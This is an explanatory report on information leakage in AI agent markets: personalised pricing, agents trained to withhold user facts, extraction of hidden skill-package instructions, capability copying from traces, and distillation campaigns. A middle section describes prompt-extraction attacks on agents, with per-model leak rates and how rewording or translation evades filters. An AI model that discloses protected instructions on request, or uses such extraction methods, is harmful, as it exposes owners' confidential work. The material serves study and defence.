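Suppose the shop has 100 such customers, half with a limit of $200 and half with a limit of $300, and each pair costs it $80. If it must charge everyone the same price, $200 earns 100 × $120 = $12,000 and $300 earns 50 × $220 = $11,000, so it posts $200. If it can tell the customers apart, it charges each one their limit and earns 50 × $120 + 50 × $220 = $17,000. By the formula for the value of information, knowing the limits is worth $5,000 to the shop, all of which comes from the customers with the higher limit.

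The shop gains even if some of its inferences are wrong. If it misjudges one customer in ten in each group, it loses five sales by quoting $300 to people who would pay only $200, and it undercharges five others. It still earns $15,900, which is $3,900 more than with a single price.

Some buyers can gain from personal prices. Someone who would pay at most $150 will not buy at $200, but a shop that recognises this customer can sell to them at $150 and still make $70. Buyers with high limits lose, so the overall effect on consumers is uncertain.

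The payment records would show a $300 purchase of headphones, approved by the buyer's own agent. If the buyers' agents belong to a sandbox economy and the shop is outside it, a supervisor would see the whole $300 leave and have no reason to question it. A supervisor looking for sold secrets would expect money to go to whoever gave up the information, but here the buyer who leaked it pays the shop extra.

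Comparing receipts could help, since the same headphones would sell for different amounts. An investigator could also send test agents with identical requests but different customer descriptions. If the shop consistently quoted higher prices when the customer was described as an audiophile, that would be good evidence of personal pricing. It would be weaker evidence about other sales, where the shop might have relied on browsing history or given a discount to somebody who asked.

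### When knowing the limit pays

No seller in the headphone experiment raised a price. The estimates came after the conversations, and the sellers had instructions to be honest, not to push expensive models and not to bring up the budget. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, gave agents accurate information about the other side and measured how the bargaining changed.

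Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran a week-long trial called Project Deal in December 2025. About seventy of its employees told Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell, what prices they hoped for and how to negotiate. The agents then posted listings and haggled on their own. They closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. Nobody can tell from these totals whether any agent worked out another user's limit, but the trial illustrates a dilemma. An agent needs to know its user's limit to decide when to accept an offer, but the other side could use the same figure to decide how hard to push.

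In the simplest of their games, a seller with cost c and a buyer with value v take turns to propose a price p for one item. Any price between c and v leaves both better off. Erdogan and colleagues score the outcome as

score = 4 × (v − p) × (p − c) / (v − c)².

An even split scores 1, and the score is 0 if one side takes everything or there is no deal. If the item costs the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer, a price of $80 scores 1 and a price of $95 scores 0.44.

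Each of the ten models tested bargained against a copy of itself. When there was time for only one offer and one reply, exact information let the agent making the offer take almost all the gains. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, sellers making the offer got 69% of the gains when the agents knew only that a profitable price existed, and 97% when they knew each other's exact figures. When the buyer made the offer, the same change in information cut the seller's share from 27% to less than 1%.

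A leak resembles the version in which only the seller knows the other side's figure. With one offer and one reply, sellers run by all ten models earned more in this version if they made the offer. If the buyer made it, sellers run by nine of the models did no better or did worse. The comparison is imperfect because the uninformed buyers also no longer knew that a profitable price existed, but it suggests that a leaked limit is most useful to a party that names the price, as shops usually do.

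Longer bargaining often restored the balance. Among completed deals with exact figures on both sides, the average score for another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six. But sellers run by xAI's Grok 4.7 still took 98.7% of the gains with six messages when they went first.

More information could also reduce the gains from trade. In one auction game, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price simultaneously. When the agents were told everyone's exact values instead of only their ranking, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so profitable trades fell through. Claude Opus 5.5 agents' gains fell from 95% of the maximum to 64%. But when pairs of agents bartered ten kinds of goods, exact values helped them find better swaps, and nine of the ten models achieved larger gains than with rankings alone. Preventing all disclosure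 of preferences would therefore also prevent some trades that benefit both sides.

Erdogan and colleagues supplied the figures in the agents' instructions, so the sellers did not have to estimate them. Neither experiment tests a seller that infers the buyer's limit from a conversation, quotes a price and risks losing the sale. A real buyer's agent could check another shop in seconds, and a shop that quoted $300 for $200 headphones might seldom sell any. Competition would protect buyers less where the product is unusual or where every shop uses the same kind of inference. The simulated sellers had one customer and no rivals, so the results do not show how much of the $5,000 in the example a real shop would collect.

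### Training agents to withhold facts

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, are more optimistic about keeping secrets. They wrote thousands of situations in which an agent has to get something done for its user while holding facts that the other side could exploit. A tenant's agent, for example, might know the highest rent the tenant can afford and the date by which they have to move. After each reply, an opposing model listed any private facts it could recover, and a judge model scored the result:

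leakage = Σ (weight × share recovered) / Σ weight.

The weights run from 1 to 3 according to how damaging the fact is. If the maximum rent has weight 3 and the moving date weight 2, a reply that reveals only the date scores 2/5, or 40%.

During training, an agent's reward was its usefulness minus half its leakage, which discouraged it from protecting the user by saying nothing useful. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, leakage fell from 37% to 6% while usefulness rose from 58% to 63%. Two other small models also improved on both measures. The agents did not appear to achieve this by lying, since at most 3.1% of sampled replies contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

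Merely prompting the agents to think about loyalty had mixed results. It roughly halved Llama's leakage, barely changed that of another small model, Marin-8B, and slightly increased that of Claude Opus 4.8, from 11.3% to 12.5%. Trained agents still leaked information, mostly by explaining too much. When the other side in a credit report dispute asked about the user's timeframe, Marin-8B gave the two-week deadline and also the reason for it, an upcoming mortgage application.

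Alavi and Nozari's finding that a buyer's limit leaks even when nobody states it can still hold, because the two papers measure different leaks. Huang and colleagues told the opposing model not to infer private facts from general statements or its own assumptions. A student's agent that hesitated over an extra $40 would probably have scored well on their test, although the headphone estimator could have estimated its budget from the hesitation. The test also scored one reply at a time, so an opponent could not combine hints from a longer conversation. The results are good evidence that agents can learn not to volunteer a deadline or a maximum price, but little evidence about whether agents can avoid revealing them through patterns of behaviour.

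### Agents that say little but trade on what they know

The difference between words and behaviour is easier to see in financial trading. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, set up thousands of small prediction markets, in each of which three AI agents traded a contract that paid 1 if a company's profits passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. In most versions each trader held one private clue, such as whether sales in a particular country had been high.

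In the easiest version, the contract paid out if at least two of the three clues were positive, and each clue was equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and the first trader's clue is positive. The chance that at least one of the other two is also positive is 3/4, so a trader seeking an immediate profit buys until the price reaches 0.75. If the clue is negative, the chance of a payout is 1/4, and the trader sells until the price reaches 0.25. The other traders can therefore infer the clue from the price, whatever the first trader says.

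In some markets the traders could also post public comments. These averaged 40 words, while the private explanations of the same trades averaged 83.5 and were longer on average in 99% of markets. Galanis calls this "information hoarding". Short comments aren't necessarily secretive, but a separate check using another model also found the traders most guarded in the opening round.

The prices were much more informative than the comments. In the two easier versions, the median market's final price gave the correct outcome a probability of almost 1. Allowing comments made no detectable difference to accuracy. In a later set of markets, Galanis told the traders what had happened in the earlier ones, including that comments had not mattered. The traders became more secretive in public, but the accuracy of prices again did not detectably change.

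This supports Alavi and Nozari's view that controlling what an agent says leaves much of the information exposed. A trader cannot profit from a clue without moving the price, and a shopper's agent must ask whether cheap headphones are comfortable for long study sessions to find out. But behaviour does not always reveal private information either. In the hardest version, where each trader saw two of three clues and the contract paid only if exactly two of the three were positive, the median price was 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Three stronger models that Galanis tested in April 2026 did better in the other versions but not in this one.

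### Changing the way agents shop

Alavi and Nozari propose three structural remedies but did not test any of them. They describe the drawbacks only in general terms, as some loss of personalisation or consistency, though the headphone example makes these more concrete.

An anonymising intermediary would rewrite the user's description as a generic request before it reached the agent that talks to sellers. The student's description would become a request for wireless headphones with a long battery life. The seller would learn less, but the agent would no longer know how much an extra $40 matters to this user and might buy the $90 pair.

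With profile rotation, an agent would describe its user differently from one session to the next, so no single conversation would reliably show whether the user was a rich or poor customer. In some sessions, however, the profile would not match the user's needs. A student's agent with a consultant's profile might ask for noise cancellation on long flights and return with the wrong recommendation.

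Federated aggregation would combine the dealings of many buyers so that no seller could link a transcript to a particular person or build up a profile over several visits. The agent could keep its full description, but the seller could not use earlier purchases to serve a returning customer better. A seller might still quote a high price on the first visit, because even an anonymous conversation shows how the buyer shops.

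In one test, a barter game, Erdogan and colleagues replaced direct bargaining with a mediator that knew both sides' exact values and proposed a trade, which each side could accept or reject in private. With four models, the mediator produced close to the largest possible gains, while in direct bargaining the same models did better with rankings than with exact values. A mediator can use sensitive figures without passing them to the other side, but both users have to trust whoever runs it, unless it runs on hardware that also hides the figures from the operator.

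The operator of an agent economy could instead make sellers commit to a price for each product before a conversation starts. This would prevent sellers from charging two customers different prices for the same headphones, but it would also eliminate any discounts from haggling. The seller could still use what it learned to steer the audiophile towards the $399.99 pair, as a helpful shop assistant would.

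## Skill packages copied from agents offered as a service

A customer that copies the working method of an agent it has hired can do every later job of the same kind without paying for the agent. Much of that method is often in a skill package, whose instructions are usually short enough to fit in a single reply from the agent.

### What a skill package contains

Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard two months later. Each package is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a text file named SKILL.md, which has a few lines of metadata followed by instructions. Everything else, including scripts and reference files, is optional. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* gives the example of a company's branding folder, which contains the instruction file, two other documents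 and a small program that applies a template.

At startup, an agent loads only the name and description of each skill package, because a model can work with only so much text at a time. When a request matches a description, the agent reads that package's full instructions, and it opens the scripts and reference files only if the job needs them. If an agent has 50 packages and is using one, the other 49 therefore take up very little of the text it can work with.

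*Inside the Skill Market* (2026), a study of packages for software engineering, found that the instruction file averages 2,078 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Maliciousness* that "Installation is a copy", meaning that the user places the folder where the agent looks for it. GitHub (2026) has a command that fetches a package directly from a code repository.

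### A large trade in free packages

Most of this copying is legitimate and free. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dashboard built on data from skills.sh, a public directory run by the software company Vercel. On 31 March 2026 the dashboard showed 90,368 published skills, 9,485 publishers and 24.3 million installs. Claw Mart, a marketplace that sells skills and ready-made agent personas, reported more than 2,000 listings at about the same time and said that creators had earned a little over 100,000 dollars.

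More recent figures are available for ClawHub, another registry, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 65,175 listings there on 22 June 2026, with 62.3 million downloads in total, and 68,096 listings on 14 July. Half of the June listings had 515 downloads or fewer, while the most downloaded tenth accounted for 47% of the total. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention rather than active use.

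Dividing Claw Mart's earnings by the installs on skills.sh gives about 0.4 cents per install, but this means little because the two figures come from different sites and many publishers have good reasons to charge nothing. *@skills* (2026) lists official collections from Amazon's cloud business (138 skills), Google (92) and the payments company Stripe, among others. These skills help agents use the publisher's products, so a free skill can bring in enough new business to cover its cost. Other skills may not be worth paying for. Odell (2026), in *The Great Agent Skills Land Grab*, argues that most of the many skills appearing on GitHub contain information that models already have.

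The gap between installs and earnings is poor evidence that value is leaking, because owners chose to give away tens of thousands of packages. It does show that payment records cover very little of the movement of skills. If a company's private package appeared among the free listings, its price of zero would not distinguish it from the packages given away by choice.

### Getting the instructions out of an agent

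Some owners keep their packages on their own servers and sell only the agent's work. Wang and colleagues tested whether a customer could obtain the hidden instructions just by talking to the agent. They installed the ten most popular packages from skills.sh in a coding agent, OpenCode, and ran it on five commercial models. They sent 120 different requests meant to extract the text of the most popular package, find-skills. They tried each request up to three times and scored the most revealing answer.

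They measured leakage in four ways. The strictest measure was whether the answer contained the complete instruction file, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. The second was how much of the file's text appeared in the answer in the same order, and the third was a numerical comparison of the two texts' meaning. The fourth was a judge model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the file had leaked. The ten plainest requests gave these results.

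| Model | Requests that produced a complete copy | Judge's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 0.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 0.99 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40% | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 0.69 |

The most effective wording raised the average share of complete copies from 48% to 72%. A test that looked only for complete copies would miss many leaks, because Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed something in the file but revealed nearly all of it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex never produced an exact copy, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to encoding errors, but its answers overlapped with the file by 78% to nearly 100% on average, depending on the style of request. The researchers also extracted the package through the ChatGPT and Claude websites.

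These tests exposed no secrets, because anyone can download find-skills. The agents in the undefended tests had no added protection for the text, so those rates apply when an owner takes no precautions.

Precautions reduced the rates sharply. A detector that screened incoming requests caught all 120 attacks and blocked none of 120 harmless questions. The researchers generated both sets themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would stop a customer who keeps rewording a request until one gets through. Adding SkillGuard-5, the researchers' structured set of protective rules, to the package ended exact copying, but much of the content still leaked in paraphrase. A filter on outgoing answers also removed every exact copy. It cut the judge's average estimate from 0.91 to 0.05 for the plainest requests and from 0.81 to 0.39 in the hardest case.

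Translated and reworded answers were harder to block. They almost never contained an exact copy, but the judge's scores stayed between 0.85 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues report that the outgoing filter let nearly all of these answers through, and they attribute this to its thresholds. Their account is hard to reconcile with the filter's rule, which blocks any answer the judge scores at 0.60 or more. How well the filter works against rewording therefore remains unclear.

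### Why a copied file may not be enough

A customer who has obtained the instructions still needs an agent that can follow them. Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, define capability as the expected success rate on a family of tasks:

capability = E[ V(x, run) ],

where V is 1 if the agent's run solves task x and 0 if it does not. The average covers both the choice of task and the chance differences between one run and the next. Capability in this sense belongs to a whole system: the model, the program that runs it (the harness), its tools, its working environment and its skills. Two systems with identical skills can therefore have very different capabilities.

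Lyu and colleagues measured the difference on 20 families of tasks, including filling in court forms, analysing financial reports and controlling a heating system. Codex, running GPT-5.5 with the relevant skills, passed 80.44% of the tasks. A weaker agent, the open-source OpenHands running the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, passed 21.13% without skills. Giving it exactly the same skills as Codex raised its score to 30.64%, which is less than a sixth of the way to Codex's score.

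An analysis of business cycles shows what was missing. The instructions tell the agent to clean the data, adjust for inflation, remove the long-run trend and compute correlations. But the source tables give the year only in the first-quarter rows. With the same instructions, the stronger agent filled in the missing years and checked that the series lined up, while the weaker agent put figures in the wrong years.

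Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, examined 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that 35.2% included steps for checking results and 49.6% explained how to recover from a failure. Skill writers may leave such steps out because a strong model works them out for itself.

The gap between 30.64% and 80.44% is not typical of all tasks, because Lyu and colleagues picked task families in which the stronger agent succeeded on the original task and the weaker one failed even with the skills. The file might be more useful on other tasks. It is also more useful to a copier with a stronger agent. When the researchers gave the four stronger agents instructions extracted through ordinary requests, those agents passed 76.10% of tasks on average, the same as with the originals. A competitor that already runs a strong model could therefore gain almost the whole capability from the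 file.

### Learning from one visible run

Many services show customers an execution trace, which records the tool calls, intermediate files, checks and corrections behind a piece of work. Lyu and colleagues used one successful trace from each family of tasks to improve a weaker agent's instructions. Another model compared the successful run with the weaker agent's failures on the same task, then added the missing steps to the skill package. Unlike distillation, this method does not retrain the weaker model.

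Each family contained 30 versions of a task. The copier worked from one, and the researchers tested the result on the other 29, three times each. They repeated the experiment with four stronger agents, which stood in for paid services, and two weaker ones.

| Service copied | Service's own pass rate | Copy using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Copy using Gemma 4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.82% | 75.16% | 78.29% |
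| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 80.44% | 72.80% | 70.77% |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.51% | 80.16% | 83.72% |
| OpenHands with MiniMax M3 | 69.61% | 71.94% | 73.91% |

The copies passed between 70.77% and 83.72% of the unseen versions, and five of the eight did better than the service they came from. With the skills but without the rewriting, Qwen had passed 30.64% and Gemma 35.59%. Lyu and colleagues express the gain as the share of the service's advantage that the copy recovers:

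recovery = (copy's rate − weaker agent's rate without skills) / (service's rate − weaker agent's rate without skills).

For the copy of Codex on Qwen, this is (72.80 − 21.13) / (80.44 − 21.13), or about 87%.

On average, preparing a copy took one recorded request to the service, about an hour, and $6.32 for the model that did the rewriting. The request count appears to cover only the successful run. The copier also needed a first version of the instructions, which could come from a public source or from further requests to the service.

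The result was another skill package, which the copier could pass on like any other. On five families, agents using packages written for Qwen in OpenHands passed 79.07% of tasks in that setup. The pass rate was 72.23% with Gemma in place of Qwen, 84.68% with Claude Code's harness in place of OpenHands, and 83.33% with both changed.

### How much the trace contributed

The weaker agent might have improved simply because a strong model rewrote its instructions. To test this, Lyu and colleagues removed the service's trace from the rewriting process for five difficult task families. Without skills, Qwen passed 7.01% of these tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the rewriting, passed 28.29%. Qwen's pass rate rose to 43.28% when the rewriting drew only on Qwen's failures, and to 71.27% when it also drew on the successful trace from Codex.

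The trace therefore added 28 percentage points, a large effect. But Qwen's rate had already risen by 36 points without it, so a provider whose service was copied this way could not fairly claim that all of the copy's performance came from its trace.

The test also lacks an important control. Lyu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks without skills, but not with them. It might have completed the tasks and produced a successful trace of its own if it had been given the same instructions as the service. This is plausible because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the four "services", passed 78.51% of tasks across all 20 families once it had the skills. The same model also worked as the rewriter, with Qwen still reaching 70.45%.

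The copier thus already had access to a model that could do much of the work, and the skills came from a public benchmark, SkillsBench. In this setting, the copier mainly gained a way to run the same tasks on a small model under its own control. A real company's trace might reveal more, because it could reflect methods the company had developed on private cases and never published. Those methods might also be harder to reconstruct from a single run, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

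The unseen tasks also closely resembled the one the copier had observed. In one family of tasks, the agent compares a staff list in a PDF with a newer spreadsheet. The unseen versions changed a salary, deleted some employees, reordered the rows or wrote the numbers in another format, but the procedure stayed the same. Passing them requires more than memorising an answer, but doesn't show that the copy could handle a task that needs a different procedure.

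Every task had an automatic check, so the copier knew when a run had succeeded. Lyu and colleagues give the legal AI company Harvey, valued at 11 billion dollars in March 2026, as an example of what specialised agents can be worth. Harvey's work includes due diligence, the investigation of a company before buying it. No program can reliably check whether a due diligence report has missed an important risk, so a copier would need lawyers to judge its agent's attempts, which would cost far more than 6.32 dollars.

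### Audits and trade secrets

Providers have a good reason to show traces. A customer who orders the business-cycle analysis needs to know that the years line up, because a misaligned series can still produce a believable correlation. But the part of the trace that proves the agent checked this also shows a reader how to check it. Tomašev and colleagues warned about this conflict between monitoring and trade secrets.

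Lyu and colleagues tested four defences on five randomly chosen families, with Codex as the service and Qwen as the copier's model.

| Defence | Copy's pass rate | Share of the service's advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.07% | 99% |
| Adding SkillGuard-5's rules to the skill | 74.12% | 91% |
| Detecting requests for the instructions | 72.35% | 88% |
| Filtering answers that reveal the instructions | 70.84% | 85% |
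| Removing intermediate details from the trace | 68.21% | 81% |

The first three defences protect the text of the skill, and the last one limits what the trace shows. SkillGuard-5 stopped all exact copying in tests by Wang and colleagues, but here it lowered the copier's score by only about five points. A copier can find initial instructions elsewhere and learn the rest from the trace. Even with a redacted trace, the finished work and the service's feedback reveal some of the method. The copier can also learn from its own agent's failures, which no service can hide.

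Redaction reduced the copy's pass rate by about 11 points. Lyu and colleagues did not measure how much harder redaction made the work to audit. A provider could remove more detail, but then a customer might be unable to tell a careful analysis from a lucky one.

One proposal is to give ordinary customers a summary of progress and results they can verify, and to show the detailed trace only to authorised auditors. Fewer people could then copy the method. But customers would have to trust the auditor, and an auditor who worked for several providers would see all of those providers' methods.

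A provider may be able to hide more of the trace when a program can check the result, because the customer can run that program and has less need of the trace. Customers have more reason to ask for the details when the result depends on judgement, but a copier then also has no quick way to tell which of its attempts are good. In the experiment, however, a program could check the result of every task, and redaction still left the copy with most of the service's advantage.

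### One ordinary purchase

Suppose a company needs 1,000 financial reports analysed each year, and a service charges $20 for each. The company buys one analysis and keeps the trace. It finds suitable initial instructions in a public registry, adapts them to a small model, and does the other 999 analyses itself for $2 each. In the first year it saves 999 × $18 = $17,982, less the cost of preparing the copy and correcting any extra mistakes.

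The service's payment records would show a single ordinary purchase of 20 dollars, the same record left by a customer who disliked the work and did not return. Twenty dollars may also be a fair arm's-length price for one analysis, although the provider would have asked for much more to teach the company how to do all 1,000. The company would pay a different supplier for the model used to rewrite the instructions, and that payment would look like any other payment for model use.

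A detector can flag requests for the hidden instructions in the service's logs, but the logs are much less useful if the customer only ordered a report. An owner could also search public registries for its own text, which would expose a copier who republished the instructions word for word but not one who rewrote them and kept them private.

In a sandbox economy, a gate could compare outgoing messages with a list of protected packages in the same way. The trace would pass if it did not repeat the instructions, and the reviewer would have no obvious reason to hold it back, because it would be part of what the customer bought.

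## Distillation of frontier models through paid access

Distillation trains one model on another model's answers, which a developer can buy at the advertised price. This changes the trained model itself, whereas a copied skill package helps a model only while the instructions are in its context. In 2026, American AI companies and security agencies accused several Chinese developers of using tens of thousands of false accounts to distill frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

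### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model in training the student. Suppose a developer wants its student to get better at repairing faulty programs. It collects 100,000 faulty programs, sends each one to the teacher and saves the repaired versions. It runs the repaired programs and throws away any that still fail. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the student's parameters, θ, to reduce

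loss(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ( yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁ … yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ ).

N is the number of saved answers, xᵢ is a prompt, and yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer to it. p_θ is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is low when the student assigns high probability to the teacher's tokens.

In the original distillation method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, including the probabilities of tokens the teacher did not choose. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that buyers of access to a commercial model do not get this distribution, so they have to train on the text alone.

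Enough text can still reveal the probabilities. Suppose that a teacher analysing a spreadsheet checks the units first 70% of the time and otherwise goes straight to the totals. If the student gives probability q to checking the units, its average loss on this choice is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = 0.7. One answer reveals little about the teacher's habits, but the share in a sample of 1,000 answers will usually be within 3 percentage points of 70%. A developer rarely needs to send the same prompt 1,000 times, because similar tasks adjust many of the same parameters. Training on one spreadsheet therefore changes how the student handles the next. Answers bought one at a time can in this way add up to a capability that extends to tasks none of the answers covered.

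The reasoning behind an answer is valuable for training, but finished answers often leave it out and providers now tend to hide it. Distillers can try to get the teacher to write it out. They can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt, and further training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Each purchase then yields little more than a score, which a reviewer would have no reason to think valuable.

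### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to US lawmakers. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Alibaba's campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and involved 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology policy group SCSP, puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000.

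| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

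Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but developers there can get it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. In one typical prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that such a request can look harmless, but it became suspicious when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

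Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations from other companies. The details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The evidence is detailed, but it comes from a competitor that supports tighter export controls on China, and SCSP labels the counts as the provider's allegations.

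The US government added its own accusations on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse the same four companies, plus StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

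China rejected the accusations the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

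The ministry is right that the technique is common. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. But the ministry's reply does not address the false accounts.

### Errors in the advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek took data from 12 American models to train its R1 and V3 models. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1, whose release the agencies date to early 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, for example, a month after R1, and xAI released Grok 4 that July. Three of the eight, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August or September, although the agencies say the distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025.

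DeepSeek cannot have trained the original R1 on outputs from any of the eight models listed. It updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. That could explain some of the list, but not the three models released after mid-2025.

Other evidence about R1 does not depend on the list. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly tied to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. The mistakes are a reason to distrust the advisory's details, especially because the agencies published no logs or test results outsiders could check.

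The agencies write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, released in 2026, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. The agencies also count GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI released that model for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to use it.

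### How much of China's progress distillation explains

In a joint report published in November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on abilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Several researchers think this extraction contributed less.

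Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers spend more of their effort on reinforcement learning. In Lambert's account, developers mostly use bought answers early in training, to give a model its first examples of how to reason or work in an unfamiliar field. About a million prompts with good answers can be enough for this stage. The developer then still has to produce and filter more examples and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that succeed. These attempts have to come from the model being trained, so the developer can't buy them from another company.

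The size of the campaigns supports this argument for DeepSeek but less for the others. Interconnects calls 150,000 exchanges negligible for a company like DeepSeek. It estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open American model, had 20 billion tokens. Data on that scale could meaningfully improve a model, although Interconnects warns that a poor match between the teacher and student models can make the student worse.

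Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek made the fewest exchanges of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February and still has one of China's strongest models. This comparison is weak evidence because Anthropic's counts cover only exchanges with Claude, and DeepSeek may have bought far more answers elsewhere. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) adds that R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning. He thinks stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

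Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. This suggests that the training data included Claude's answers, but it doesn't show how much they helped or whether the developers bought them, since people also post Claude's answers on public websites. Narrowing gaps on standard tests are also inconclusive because, as SCSP points out, a company's own engineering could have produced the same improvement. A direct test would train the same model with and without the purchased answers, and only the accused companies can run it.

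The gains from distillation may also be limited. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a developer catch up, and that the developer needs better methods of its own to have a chance of overtaking. The limit is not absolute, since Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of its larger Opus, and Interconnects credits much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

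### What the answers would have cost

Anthropic's totals count exchanges, not tokens or dollars, so any estimate of the bill is illustrative. Suppose each exchange in the Alibaba campaign used 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, at $3 and $15 per million. One exchange would then cost

1,000 × $3/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $15/1,000,000 = $0.033,

and 28.8 million exchanges would cost about $950,000. Spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, this is $38 and about 26 exchanges a day per account.

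Those prices match what Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it launched in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, launched at $5 and $25. The following estimates show that the length of the exchanges affects the cost more than the choice between the two models. The last two rows use Interconnects' range of lengths and are deliberately high for the price used, because they price every token as output.

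| Assumed exchange | Price per million tokens (input, output) | Total | Per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | $3, $15 | $0.95 million | $38 |
| 1,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | $5, $25 | $1.6 million | $63 |
| 10,000 tokens out | $3, $15 | $4.3 million | $173 |
| 25,000 tokens out | $5, $25 | $18 million | $720 |

The buyers may have paid much less. Uren reports that Chinese customers of grey-market resellers pay as much as 70% to 90% below official prices. At those discounts, the $950,000 would fall to between $95,000 and $285,000. Resellers can offer these prices partly because they collect free sign-up credits and partly because some of them charge for a frontier model but supply answers from a cheaper one.

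According to Just Security, American frontier companies invest billions in training compute. The estimates in the table are between 0.1% and 1.8% of one billion dollars. This comparison overstates the buyer's savings, because the buyer gets only some of the teacher's abilities and must still pay to train a model that can absorb them. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Representative Pat Harrigan, who sponsors a bill on the subject, thinks foreign developers can follow American ones for "5 to 10% of the spend". Harrigan did not explain the figure, but it seems to cover the whole cost of following, of which the answers would be one part.

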